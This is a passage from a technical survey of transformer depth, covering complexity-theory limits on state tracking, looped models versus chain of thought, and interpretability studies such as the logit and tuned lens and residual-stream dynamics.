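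A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ may be a long way off, since *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. Some limits on transformers need only the weaker assumption that TC0 doesn't contain every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. It would be much more surprising if this assumption were false than if TC0 equaled NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, if the assumption holds, a fixed stack of layers can't reliably work out what follows from a long list of if-then rules.

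The five-item puzzle matters because many practical tasks contain it, such as tracking a list as a program swaps its entries, or tracking who holds which coin as people in a story trade them. Merrill and colleagues prove that following a chess game is equally hard if the text gives only the starting and ending square of each move. Standard chess notation, which also names the piece, may make the task easier.

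### Following a chain in rounds

A transformer doesn't always need one layer for each step of a problem. Suppose a text contains 16 links, from item 0 to item 1, from item 1 to item 2 and so on up to item 16, and the model has to find where the chain from item 0 ends. Following one link at a time takes 16 steps, each depending on the one before.

A faster method starts by giving every item a pointer to the item one link away. Each round then replaces every item's pointer with the pointer of the item it points to.

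| Round | Item 0 looks up | Item 0 then points to | Links covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Item 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Item 1 | Item 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Item 2 | Item 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Item 4 | Item 8 | 8 |
| 4 | Item 8 | Item 16 | 16 |

When item 0 looks up item 8, item 8 already points to item 16, because all the items update their pointers at the same time. This takes about 64 lookups instead of 16, but only four rounds. A chain of 1,000 links would take ten rounds, and one of a million would take 20. Attention is well suited to such a lookup. The query is the name of the item to find, each item's key is its own name, and the value is its pointer. A language model's positions can use only earlier text, so this simple version works if the text lists the links from the end of the chain backwards.

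*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to finite automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. A model can merge updates in pairs, as in the parallel calculation for Mamba, by working out what each pair does to every possible state instead of working out the state after every update. In the cup puzzle, the swap of 1 and 3 followed by the swap of 3 and 5 becomes one rearrangement, which moves the ball at 1 to 5, the ball at 3 to 1 and the ball at 5 to 3. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate every finite automaton this way, using a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

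They use the word "shortcut" for any solution with far fewer layers than updates, and some shortcuts have a fixed depth. A single transformer layer can track the light switch, since attention can add up the presses and the feed-forward part can check whether the total is odd. More generally, they prove that a fixed depth is enough for any automaton that can be split into counters and simple memory units. It is not enough for groups like the rearrangements of five items, unless TC0 = NC1. The general construction is also impractical for large automata, because the feed-forward part may have to grow doubly exponentially with the number of states.

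Logarithmic depth also helps with problems beyond finite automata. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that it is enough to decide whether two points in a network are connected (cited in Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, *Inside the Loop*, 2026). Under standard conjectures, fixed depth is not enough. Part of the explanation is that each round can double the distance covered. If a model knows which points are at most four links apart, it can work out in one more round which are at most eight apart, although it needs room to record something about every pair.

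An ordinary transformer can't add layers when it receives a longer text, but a looped transformer can run its block more times. Doubling suits a loop because every round performs the same operation.

### Written tokens compared with loops

Chain of thought is another way past the limit. A model could solve the cup puzzle by writing down the arrangement after every swap. Each new token would then depend only on the last arrangement and the next swap, which a fixed number of layers can handle. Five balls have only 120 possible arrangements, so a single token can record the current one even though a token carries little information.

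*Learning to Read Events* cites a 2024 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that covers all such cases. A transformer can solve every problem that a finite automaton can if the number of tokens it writes grows in proportion to the length of the input. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) adds that a transformer can simulate any computation if it can write enough steps.

A short chain of thought adds much less. According to *LED* (2026), a transformer stays within TC0 if the number of tokens it writes grows only logarithmically with the input length. This is because a circuit can check all the possible texts in parallel and pick the one in which every token is what the model would have written. With a vocabulary of two tokens, for example, there are only 1,024 possible texts of ten tokens. A larger vocabulary makes the number much bigger, but it still grows only polynomially with the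 input length.

The tokens also have to contain results. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) examines meaningless filler tokens, which give the model more positions to compute in. With enough filler, a transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0. It can't solve problems outside TC0, because the filler is known in advance and the model can process it all in parallel.

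Looping also adds power in this theory only if the number of loops grows with the input. A model that runs a block 32 times, or even 1,000 times, on every input still has a fixed depth, so it stays within TC0. A stack of separate layers with the same total depth could do everything the looped model does, since training could in principle give the layers identical weights.

When it does grow, looping can need far fewer sequential steps than chain of thought. For 1,000 swaps, about ten rounds of doubling replace up to 1,000 written arrangements. Sesodia and colleagues cite two supporting results. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a loop can simulate a step of chain of thought, and Xu and Sato found that looping makes better use of parallel computation in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025).

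Fewer sequential steps do not necessarily mean less computation, though. Ten rounds over 1,000 positions require 10,000 position updates, while the written solution adds only 1,000 positions to the text. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) leaves a comparison of total arithmetic to future work. It concludes that looping is efficient for deterministic problems that allow parallel solutions, whereas chain of thought allows probabilistic inference. A model that samples its tokens can make a random choice, build on it and reach a different result on the next run. Written tokens also add positions where the model can store its work, while a looped model must reuse the same positions on every loop.

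### When carrying a state adds nothing

A classical recurrent network can solve the cup puzzle with one layer, because its update rule can combine the old arrangement with the next swap. One might expect the same of state-space models such as S4 and Mamba, which also carry a hidden state from token to token. Merrill and colleagues proved that these models are limited to TC0, just like transformers. Their update has the form

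s(t) = A(t) s(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

where x(t) is the input at token t, and A(t) and B(t) are matrices. If the state starts at zero, then after three tokens it is

s(3) = A(3)A(2)B(1)x(1) + A(3)B(2)x(2) + B(3)x(3)

The model can therefore skip the intermediate states if it can compute these products directly. In S4, A is the same for every token, so the products are powers of one matrix. In Mamba, A(t) depends on the input but is diagonal, so it only multiplies each entry of the state by a number. Threshold circuits can compute both kinds of product in fixed depth, whereas merging updates in pairs takes logarithmic depth.

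Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, just as 2 × 3 equals 3 × 2, so the product of the A matrices can't record which swap came first. Stacking several layers makes the result depend on order in some ways, but a fixed number of layers still can't compute anything outside TC0.

The limit disappears if each input can select a full matrix to multiply the state by. Suppose the state has five entries, with a 1 for the cup that holds the ball and a 0 for the others. Each swap of two cups is a matrix that exchanges two entries, and multiplying the state by these matrices in order tracks the ball exactly. Merrill and colleagues built a model with input-dependent matrices and found that one layer learned to combine permutations. The update is still linear, so a computer can merge the steps in pairs.

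Other designs achieve this with more restricted matrices. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* reports that Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent design, can track any finite state if its matrices may have negative eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector in a particular direction. Swapping two entries leaves their sum unchanged but reverses the sign of their difference, so a swap has an eigenvalue of −1, and a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can't perform it. Because this version of Gated DeltaNet can already track any finite state, adding attention doesn't improve its state tracking.

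### Limits of the theorems

Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their bound applies only to sufficiently long inputs and doesn't rule out a practical transformer solving hard problems on shorter ones. For example, if a 32-layer transformer used two layers for each round of the doubling method, it could complete 16 rounds and combine 65,536 swaps. A text with that many swaps would be longer than most prompts.

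Constructing a solution doesn't show that training will find it. Liu and colleagues found that shallow transformers trained on a range of automata did learn shortcuts, but these often failed on sequences longer than those in training. Recurrent networks did better when the training data gave less information about the intermediate states. Training transformers to output each state led them to learn the step-by-step solution instead.

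Training can also fail when a model has more than enough layers in theory. Sesodia and colleagues trained models to follow links around a cycle of 16 items, where no two items are more than eight steps apart in the shorter direction. At one learning rate, a 32-layer model with separate weights failed in all five runs, while a four-layer block looped eight times succeeded in all five. At a lower rate, the 32-layer model succeeded in four of five runs. Merrill and colleagues also found that transformers and state-space models did worse than recurrent networks even on state-tracking problems that are easier than the five-item puzzle and that no theorem rules out.

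Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using trained transformers to test the conjecture. If a transformer learned a problem thought to lie outside TC0 and then solved much harder cases perfectly, that would be a hint that the problem is in TC0. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the transformer might lack the necessary power or might not have learned to use it.

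## Reading the model's prediction at each layer

Theorems set limits on what a stack of layers can compute, but not on what the layers of a particular trained model do within those limits. Researchers can study this by turning the residual stream partway up the stack into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. If each layer refines an estimate, predictions made this way after every layer should get steadily better. Researchers can read looped and recurrent models in much the same way, but most of the evidence comes from ordinary transformers.

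### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's own final steps (normalization, the unembedding matrix W_U and the softmax) to the state after any layer l:

p(l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(h(l)))

The logit lens is named after logits, the scores that go into the softmax. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues trace the method to 2020. That year, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-2 and found that the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one from layer to layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues also point out that applying the lens at a layer amounts to setting all later layers' updates to zero.

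Suppose a four-layer model has just read "The capital of France is", and its vocabulary has only two tokens, "Paris" and "the". Its state is a pair of numbers, which are the scores of the two tokens if we ignore normalization. "Paris" starts at −1 and "the" at 2, and each layer adds 1 to the score of "Paris". The last layer also subtracts 2 from the score of "the", as it does on every text. The logit lens gives "Paris" a probability of 12% after the first layer, 27% after the second, 50% after the third and 95% after the last.

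In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of readout on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They gave it 4,000 unfinished texts and checked how often each layer's top token matched the model's final prediction. The two matched for about a third of the texts in the bottom few layers, and the share rose quickly from layer 10 onwards. They concluded that the model often settles its prediction at a low layer. An early match doesn't quite prove this, because a token can rank first at a low layer, drop in rank, and be first again at the end.

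Geva and colleagues also found that the feed-forward part usually left the leading token in the lead, even when its own update favoured another. When the lead did change, it usually went to a token that neither the old state nor the update had ranked first. For example, if the state scores three tokens at 5, 4 and 0, and the update adds −3, 0 and 2, the second token wins with a score of 4. They suggest that the feed-forward part may work by vetoing the leader. Even in the last layer, these changes were not just small refinements. Of 100 they inspected there, 34 led to a related word, such as from "later" to "earlier", and 66 led to a distant one, such as from "people" to "same".

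### The tuned lens

The logit lens works much less well on some other models. When Belrose and colleagues tried it on the language models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token, the word the model had just read, rather than a plausible next word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced nothing sensible before layer 21. It also systematically favoured some tokens. At most layers of this model, the average prediction differed from the average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between a small and a large model of the Pythia family.

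They give two reasons for these failures. The updates of later layers may have an average far from zero, so leaving them out removes a constant that the unembedding matrix relies on. Different layers may also represent the same information in different directions. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A_l and a vector b_l for each layer:

p(l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_l h(l) + b_l))

To find A_l and b_l, Belrose and colleagues ran the model on ordinary text and adjusted them to make the lens's prediction match the model's final one. The measure of mismatch was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical:

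KL = Σ p_final(v) · log(p_final(v) / p_l(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The model's own weights stay fixed. Since the target is the model's final prediction and not the actual next word, the lens doesn't lower its loss by learning facts that the model hasn't learned.

In the example, the last layer always subtracts 2 from the score of "the". A tuned lens can learn this and subtract 2 in advance.

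| After layer | State (Paris, the) | "Paris" by logit lens | "Paris" by tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2) | 12% | 50% |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | (2, 2) | 50% | 88% |
| 4 | (3, 0) | 95% | 95% |

When both lenses are applied to the same states, almost half of the final probability appears in the last layer with the logit lens, while that layer adds little with the tuned lens. The tuned lens's earlier predictions correctly account for the subtraction, although no layer before the fourth has performed it.

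On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens, and its predictions tended to converge smoothly to the model's final prediction. A correction trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers, which suggests that these layers represent information in similar ways.

### Do the updates point downhill?

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether updates point against the gradient of the loss, as Jastrzębski and colleagues had derived and measured in image networks. They used Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. At every layer, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, though its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. Nearly all of the measured cosines were below −0.0006, compared with only 5% of the cosines between random vectors.

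The 95% is a share of texts, not of single predictions, because each vector covered a whole text of 2,048 tokens, with 4,096 numbers per token. Averaging over that many tokens can make a slight tendency look very reliable. Suppose the cosine at a single token averages −0.01 and typically varies by 0.016, as it would for random vectors of 4,096 numbers. About 27% of the single-token updates would then point uphill. If the vectors have about the same length at every token, the variation over 2,048 tokens shrinks to less than 0.0004, and practically every text has a negative cosine.

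The random vectors are also a weak baseline because they spread evenly over 8.4 million dimensions, while the states of real models often have a few dimensions that vary far more than the rest, as Belrose and colleagues note. A stricter test would pair each update with the gradient from a different text. If the cosine stayed negative, the layers might only be making a general adjustment that helps on almost any text, such as raising the scores of common words.

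A cosine of −0.05 means that 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, a quarter of the share in the last blocks of the image network. The measurement is good evidence that updates tend to lower the loss, but it leaves most of their content unexplained, as it did in the image network.

### Common words first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2026) used the tuned lens to study four open models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top predicted token after each layer. They also ranked all tokens by how often they occur in Wikipedia. The ten most common, which include "the", make up about a quarter of the text.

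After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of these ten tokens was the top prediction for more than 75% of the passages, compared with 33% after the last layer. Rarer tokens became the top prediction more often as depth increased, and the other three models showed the same trend. About 80% of the early guesses from the top ten had changed by the last layer, as had almost all early guesses of rare tokens. Some of the changes to top-ten guesses follow from the ten tokens' falling share, since a drop from 75% to 33% requires at least 56% of those guesses to change.

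Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". They argue that the first layers have gathered little context, and that without context the best guess is a common word. But the trained lens could also produce this pattern. If a state contained nothing that the lens could use, training would still set b_l to favour the tokens that the model predicts most often. With the logit lens, which has no trained parts, rare tokens dominate the early layers' predictions. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known trouble with early states.

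Two checks tested the tuned lens for bias. In early layers, the average probability it gave each token was close to the final layer's average, so it did not exaggerate common words overall. However, training rewards this match regardless of what the states contain. In the second, stronger check, the lens was retrained with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent guess in early layers, which suggests that the states themselves favour it.

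### Options, facts and parts of speech

The paper then examines whether harder predictions take more layers. One case study used tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as answering exam questions with options A to D or classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The valid options rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the stack, and the later layers selected among them. In Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked letter kept changing on exam questions. On film reviews, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer.

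Gupta and colleagues confirmed the two phases without using the lens. They took the vector at the answer position from a run on a review and substituted it at the same position and layer in a run on an exam question. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. At a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative", because by then the vector determined what kind of answer the model would give. In three of the four models, the switch happened at about the layer the lens had indicated. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed it too late because near misses such as "neutral" were among the top tokens. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, but collecting the options and choosing one look more like two different jobs than repeated work on one estimate.

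For factual questions, Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which each token of a correct answer became the model's top prediction. In Pythia-6.9B, this was around layer 15 for one-token answers and layer 25 for the first token of longer ones. In three-token answers, like "New York City", the first, second and third tokens became the top prediction around layers 27, 20 and 12. The later tokens are easier to predict because the model has already read the earlier ones. When the model answered incorrectly, longer answers did not need more layers than one-token answers, although their later tokens still tended to become the top prediction at earlier layers than the first.

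In the last case study, which compared parts of speech, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues infer that easy words need less depth. But if the readout favours "the" in early layers on almost every text, it will match the model's final choice early whenever that choice is "the". The model may still have needed all its layers to rule out the alternatives.

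### Does replacing a guess refine it?

The top token can change even when each layer makes only a very small change to the scores. In the example, the logit lens ranks "the" first after two layers and "Paris" first at the end, yet the score of "Paris" rises by the same amount at every layer. The share of guesses that change therefore can't show whether the layers work gradually.

Whether replacing "the" with "Paris" counts as refinement also depends on the definition. It does if refinement means lowering the loss, as it does for Jastrzębski and colleagues, but not in the stricter sense of Greff and colleagues, because "the" is not a rough estimate of "Paris". A layer that looks up the capital of France lowers the loss by contributing something new, which layers don't do under the iterative inference hypothesis. The loss can therefore fall whether layers are refining an existing estimate or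 adding something new.

In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on 330 English idioms with the last word removed, and applied the logit lens at every layer. The median loss on the missing word fell at almost every layer, even for idioms that the model got wrong. They present this as support for the iterative inference hypothesis.

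The top tokens for individual idioms changed more abruptly. After "every cloud has a silver", the lens gave "coin", "ware" and "medal", then "fish" from layer 6 to layer 22, and "lining" from layer 23 on. After "pie in the", it gave "same", "midst", "pudding", "mouth" and "pie" before changing to "sky" in layer 38. "Ware" and "fish" are good continuations of "silver" alone, but "lining" requires the rest of the saying, so it looks as if new information arrived from earlier words. The probability of "lining" may have been rising before layer 23, but a smooth median can also result from sudden changes at different layers for different idioms.

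### Slow convergence as a sign of doubt

Brothers and colleagues also propose that how quickly a prediction settles reflects how certain the model is. They measured the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word it chose. The average was 0.43 for correct completions and 1.91 for wrong ones, which correspond to probabilities of about 65% and 15%. A randomly chosen correct completion has a lower value than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time.

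That figure uses only the last layer, so it measures confidence in the final prediction, not how fast the model reached it. The plots also show a gap between right and wrong answers at earlier layers, but correct predictions don't always form early. After "never", the top token was "theless" for 35 layers, and the correct word, "mind", replaced it only in the last layer, with a probability of about 3%.

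A more direct measure of speed is prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. Belrose and colleagues calculated it for Pythia 12B on eleven multiple-choice tasks. Questions whose answers the model had settled on later in training also tended to need more layers, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.66. Prediction depth is less closely related to mistakes. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) compares prediction depth with wrong answers across five models and several datasets. Almost all the correlations (97%) were positive, but 80% were below 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation, so late settling is a poor predictor of mistakes.

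### A chess network that drops correct moves

Chess makes it easier to tell whether later layers improve a prediction, since a move can be objectively right. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source engine, in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The engine's transformer has 15 layers and one sequence position for each square of the board, and it gives a probability for every legal move. The engine normally combines this network with a search through possible continuations, but the network also plays well without search.

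Leela normalizes the residual stream after each addition, so the ordinary logit lens can't be applied directly. To read the prediction at a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues set the updates of all later layers to zero but kept their normalization steps. This gave them 16 players, one for the input and one for each layer, and every pair played 200 games.

| Readout from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
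| Input | 354 |
| Layer 6 | 1,004 |
| Layer 12 | 1,121 |
| Layer 14 | 1,731 |
| Layer 15 (full network) | 2,264 |

Playing strength rose at almost every layer, but 60% of the total gain came in the last three. The network's ranking of the moves changed even less smoothly. Its correlation with the final ranking was negative at first, stayed low through the middle layers and rose sharply near the end. In GPT-2 models, the same measure rose almost linearly.

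The network also found the solutions to some puzzles at an intermediate layer and then dropped them. Many of these solutions were sacrifices or other forcing moves, and the late layers tended to favor safe play. To test whether this tendency explained the dropped solutions, Sandmann and colleagues changed the state just before the last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, and it recovered 62.4% of the dropped solutions. It solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved.

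Leela's training target comes from a search. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, and on average it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the target doesn't explain why the network prefers the safe moves in these positions. In 77.5% of these puzzles, the prediction after layer 14 was closer to the target than the final one, so the last layer increased the loss. They had picked these puzzles because the network ended up wrong, and on puzzles that it solved, the last layer helped. Training lowers the average loss, and a layer can do that while making some predictions worse.

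Belrose and colleagues saw something similar in three small language models. When the examples in a prompt had wrong answers, the models were more accurate at intermediate layers than at the final layer, where accuracy fell to chance. But a text that begins with wrong answers may well continue with them, so the late layers could have improved the prediction of the text while making the answer less accurate.

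The contrast between chess and language may be partly due to the method. If the final classifier can't read the chess network's middle states, its playing strength will seem to stall there even if those layers are doing useful work. Sandmann and colleagues think these layers build features that the last ones use. They also note that the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the final output, which penalizes the kind of disagreement they were looking for. Some of the smoothness in language models may therefore come from the tuned lens, but not all of it, because GPT-2 looks fairly smooth even with the logit lens. Differences in normalization and in the number of possible outputs may also contribute.

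### What a readout can miss or add

A trained lens can hide intermediate steps. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and its state after some layer represents France. If a single matrix can map countries to their capitals, the tuned lens may output "Paris" before the model has computed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. A lens that matches the final prediction more closely can therefore be less accurate about the steps that led to it.

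Other information may not show up at all. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may rely on something that never appears among the top tokens, and may overwrite a token that does. Training a lens doesn't always help with this. *LatentLens* (2026) examines four models that take in images as vectors placed among the text tokens. It reports that the tuned lens made the readouts at the image positions easier to interpret in one model, by 1.8 percentage points, and harder in the other three.

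A prediction can be readable from the state without the model using it. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the state that most affected the tuned lens's prediction. They then replaced the state's value along each direction with its average and measured how much the model's final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

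In an experiment on Pythia 160M, researchers replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from another text, then compared how the lens's prediction and the model's prediction changed. The changes were more similar at later layers, and more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. The lens therefore picks up information that the model uses. But the model may use it for something other than a guess at the next token, especially in early layers, where the changes were least similar.

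## How the hidden state moves from layer to layer

A layer readout shows only what a hidden state implies about the next token. Researchers can also study the state without decoding it, by measuring its length and direction after every layer or by perturbing it and tracking how it changes through later layers. These methods detect changes that no readout would show, but it is harder to tell what function those changes serve.

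### A state that keeps getting longer

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm of the hidden state (its length as a vector) grew by about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL between layers 5 and 41. At that rate, the state doubles in length about every 16 layers. If the rate held for all 48 layers, the final state would be about 8.3 times as long as the first.

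Later updates must be longer than earlier ones to produce this curve, because updates of constant length would increase the norm by at most the same amount at every layer. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that norms also grow in newer models, often by several orders of magnitude between the embedding and the last layers.

Normalization may explain why the hidden state grows from layer to layer. It gives a layer the same input for the states (3, 4) and (30, 40), but to erase the first entry, the layer would have to add −3 to the first state and −30 to the second. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that old content is therefore hard to erase but easy to outweigh with larger additions. If each layer's addition is 4.5% larger than the previous layer's, content from layer 5 ends up with about a fifth of the weight of comparable content from layer 41.

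Several models from the research group EleutherAI don't fit this pattern. Their norm fell at some layers, which suggests that a model can sometimes predict its own scale well enough to erase content. The evidence for the explanation is also indirect. Heimersheim and Turner fed random vectors of standard length into the feed-forward parts of GPT-2 XL, and the outputs still grew at the observed rate from layer 30 to layer 43. The attention matrices grew at a similar rate. At least part of the growth is therefore built into the weights, but as a commenter on their post pointed out, this doesn't show why training produced it.

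The state's growth matters because a layer's input depends far more on the state's direction than on its size, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes. An update that is perpendicular to the state and 30% as long turns the state by 17 degrees and lengthens it by about 4.5%. If the state were 8.3 times as long, the same update would turn it by only 2 degrees. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes this as an implicit inhibitor, since a layer can add an update and still have little effect.

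In GPT-2 XL, however, the late updates are longer too, so we can't conclude from the state's growing norm alone that late layers change it less. An update's effect depends on its length relative to the state (covered in the next section) and on the angle between them. Heimersheim and Turner calculated that if the updates' directions were unrelated to the state's, they would be too short to explain its growth. The updates must therefore point partly in the state's direction, and that part lengthens the state without turning it.

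### Similar from one layer to the next

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) used methods from neuroscience for studying how the activity of many neurons changes over time. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and recorded the hidden state at the last token before the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. This gave them 64 states per passage, each with 4,096 entries.

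They then compared each entry with the same entry one step later. Across the passages, the correlation was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. The angle between successive states also shrank, yet the distance between them grew, most steeply in the last third of the model. The distance can grow while the angle shrinks because the state vector gets longer. A vector of length 10 that turns by 20 degrees moves about 3.5 units, while one of length 80 that turns by 10 degrees moves about 14.

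A value can change a lot between layers and still have a correlation of 0.8 with its old value. If the update is uncorrelated with the old value and has 75% of its standard deviation across texts, the correlation between the old and new values is 1/√(1 + 0.75²), or 0.8. Residual connections make high correlations likely even in a network with random weights, so the correlations show continuity between layers but not that the layers are improving an estimate.

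Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each entry against its rate of change and found that the average entry circled about 11 times through the model. The circling disappeared when they shuffled the order of the layers. They compare these paths to unstable periodic orbits, but even random ups and downs trace clockwise loops on this kind of plot, because a value rises while its rate of change is positive and falls while it is negative.

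### Pushing a state off its path

A stronger test is to move the hidden state and see whether it comes back. Fernando and Guitchounts laid a grid of points over the plane defined by the two directions in which the states varied most. They replaced the state at a chosen layer with the vector for each point in turn and followed it through the next 12 attention and feed-forward sublayers.

The study's accounts of the result conflict. According to the results section of the original paper, states recovered well from changes at layers 7, 15 and 23 but badly from changes at layers 0 and 31. According to the abstract, however, the attractor-like behaviour occurs in the lower layers. In a later conference version, Fernando and Guitchounts report a pull towards the starting position only at layers 0 and 7, and orderly movement in other directions at later layers. They call the result preliminary.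 The plane also covers only two of 4,096 dimensions, so a state that returns to its old position in the plane could still be far from its old path.

An attractor is a state or set of states that nearby states approach when the same rule is applied repeatedly. The simplest kind is a fixed point, which a looped model can have. An ordinary transformer applies a different rule at each layer and then stops, so even if a disturbed hidden state returned to its original path, that path would not be an attractor in the usual sense. Suppose one layer moves a number halfway to 0 and the next moves it halfway to 10. Starting values of 4 and 8 become 2 and 4, and then 6 and 7. The gap shrinks from 4 to 1, so the layers correct a disturbance, but they have no fixed point in common.

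Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, argues that attractors need a finite-time definition when a model has between 6 and about 100 layers. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, offer one. They call a set of states a basin if the remaining layers turn all of them into the same output. This definition is useful, but it drops the idea of a resting point. The basin depends on which layers remain, so it would be different one layer later.

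### Robust in some directions

Measuring recovery by angle can also mislead. Suppose a disturbance changes the state (1, 0) to (1, 1), a turn of 45 degrees. If the next layers add (9, 0) to both states, they become (10, 0) and (10, 1), which are about 6 degrees apart. The layers haven't corrected the disturbance, since the difference between the two states is still (0, 1).

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after researchers inject a vector, the angle between the disturbed and undisturbed states shrinks over later layers. The study also found that the part of the disturbance along the injected direction faded, which is more informative than the shrinking angle because plain addition would have left that part unchanged. It may still have moved into other directions instead of disappearing.

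In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the hidden state after an early layer in six language models, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the state moved near the last layer. Small rotations had little effect, but the effect grew once the rotation was large enough. They then compared directions with a known meaning, such as the average difference between prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home", with mixtures of two such directions.

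According to the fitted exponent, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions had to be about 5% larger than either one alone to take effect. The sizes would be the same if only the overall size of the change mattered. Random directions showed no such difference. The effect is small, but it appeared in all six models, and it suggests that later layers suppress noise while letting meaningful changes through.

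Training produces this robustness. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found no stable regions in models with random weights, and the boundaries between regions sharpened during training. A robust model can still have layers that enlarge some disturbances. Farid found that training makes each layer of Pythia models stretch small disturbances more, but the directions that successive layers stretch become less aligned, so a disturbance that one layer enlarges doesn't necessarily grow again at the next.

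*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for basins. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, they compared states from real text with synthetic states that had the same averages and correlations between entries. Real states got moderately longer as they passed through the layers, but synthetic ones often got shorter. A state can shrink only if the update points against it, which is unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions. After more layers, the synthetic states began to grow at close to the normal rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as a return to the region where real states lie.

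The region of natural states contains more than one basin. When Finlayson and colleagues traced a circle through two natural states, the layers stretched the part between them, which pushes the two apart. They found no such stretching between pairs of synthetic states. A disturbed state may therefore end up among natural states without returning to the path of its own text. Many of these experiments removed the preceding text to isolate the feed-forward parts, so they show less about recovery through attention.

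Error correction can occur with or without iterative refinement. Each gate in a digital circuit restores its voltage to a clean zero or one, even though different gates may compute different things. Transformer layers could likewise correct errors in their inputs while carrying out separate steps.

### Three geometric phases

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, looked for stages in the hidden state's path through the layers. They trained tuned lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each lens, they identified the directions in which it corrects the state most strongly, ignoring the words it decodes. They then compared these directions between neighbouring layers, scoring them 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

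The score rose in the early layers, stayed nearly level and fell near the end. On average, these three phases took up 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers. In the first phase, the states spread over more and more directions. In the second, this spread stayed about constant while the lens's prediction became more concentrated. In the third, the updates grew by up to a factor of ten and narrowed to fewer directions.

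Deeper models had a longer middle phase. This phase accounted for about nine of every ten additional layers in the Qwen models and about six of every ten in the OLMo models. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that deeper models use most of their extra layers to choose between candidates that the early layers have already produced.

The number of phases depends partly on the method, which assumes a single rise and fall and looks for one boundary in each half of the stack. The positions of the boundaries are more informative, since they changed little when Lombardo and colleagues varied how many directions they compared. The directions also come from the trained lens, and the model may not use them in the same way. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they didn't intervene on the model to test what the phases do.

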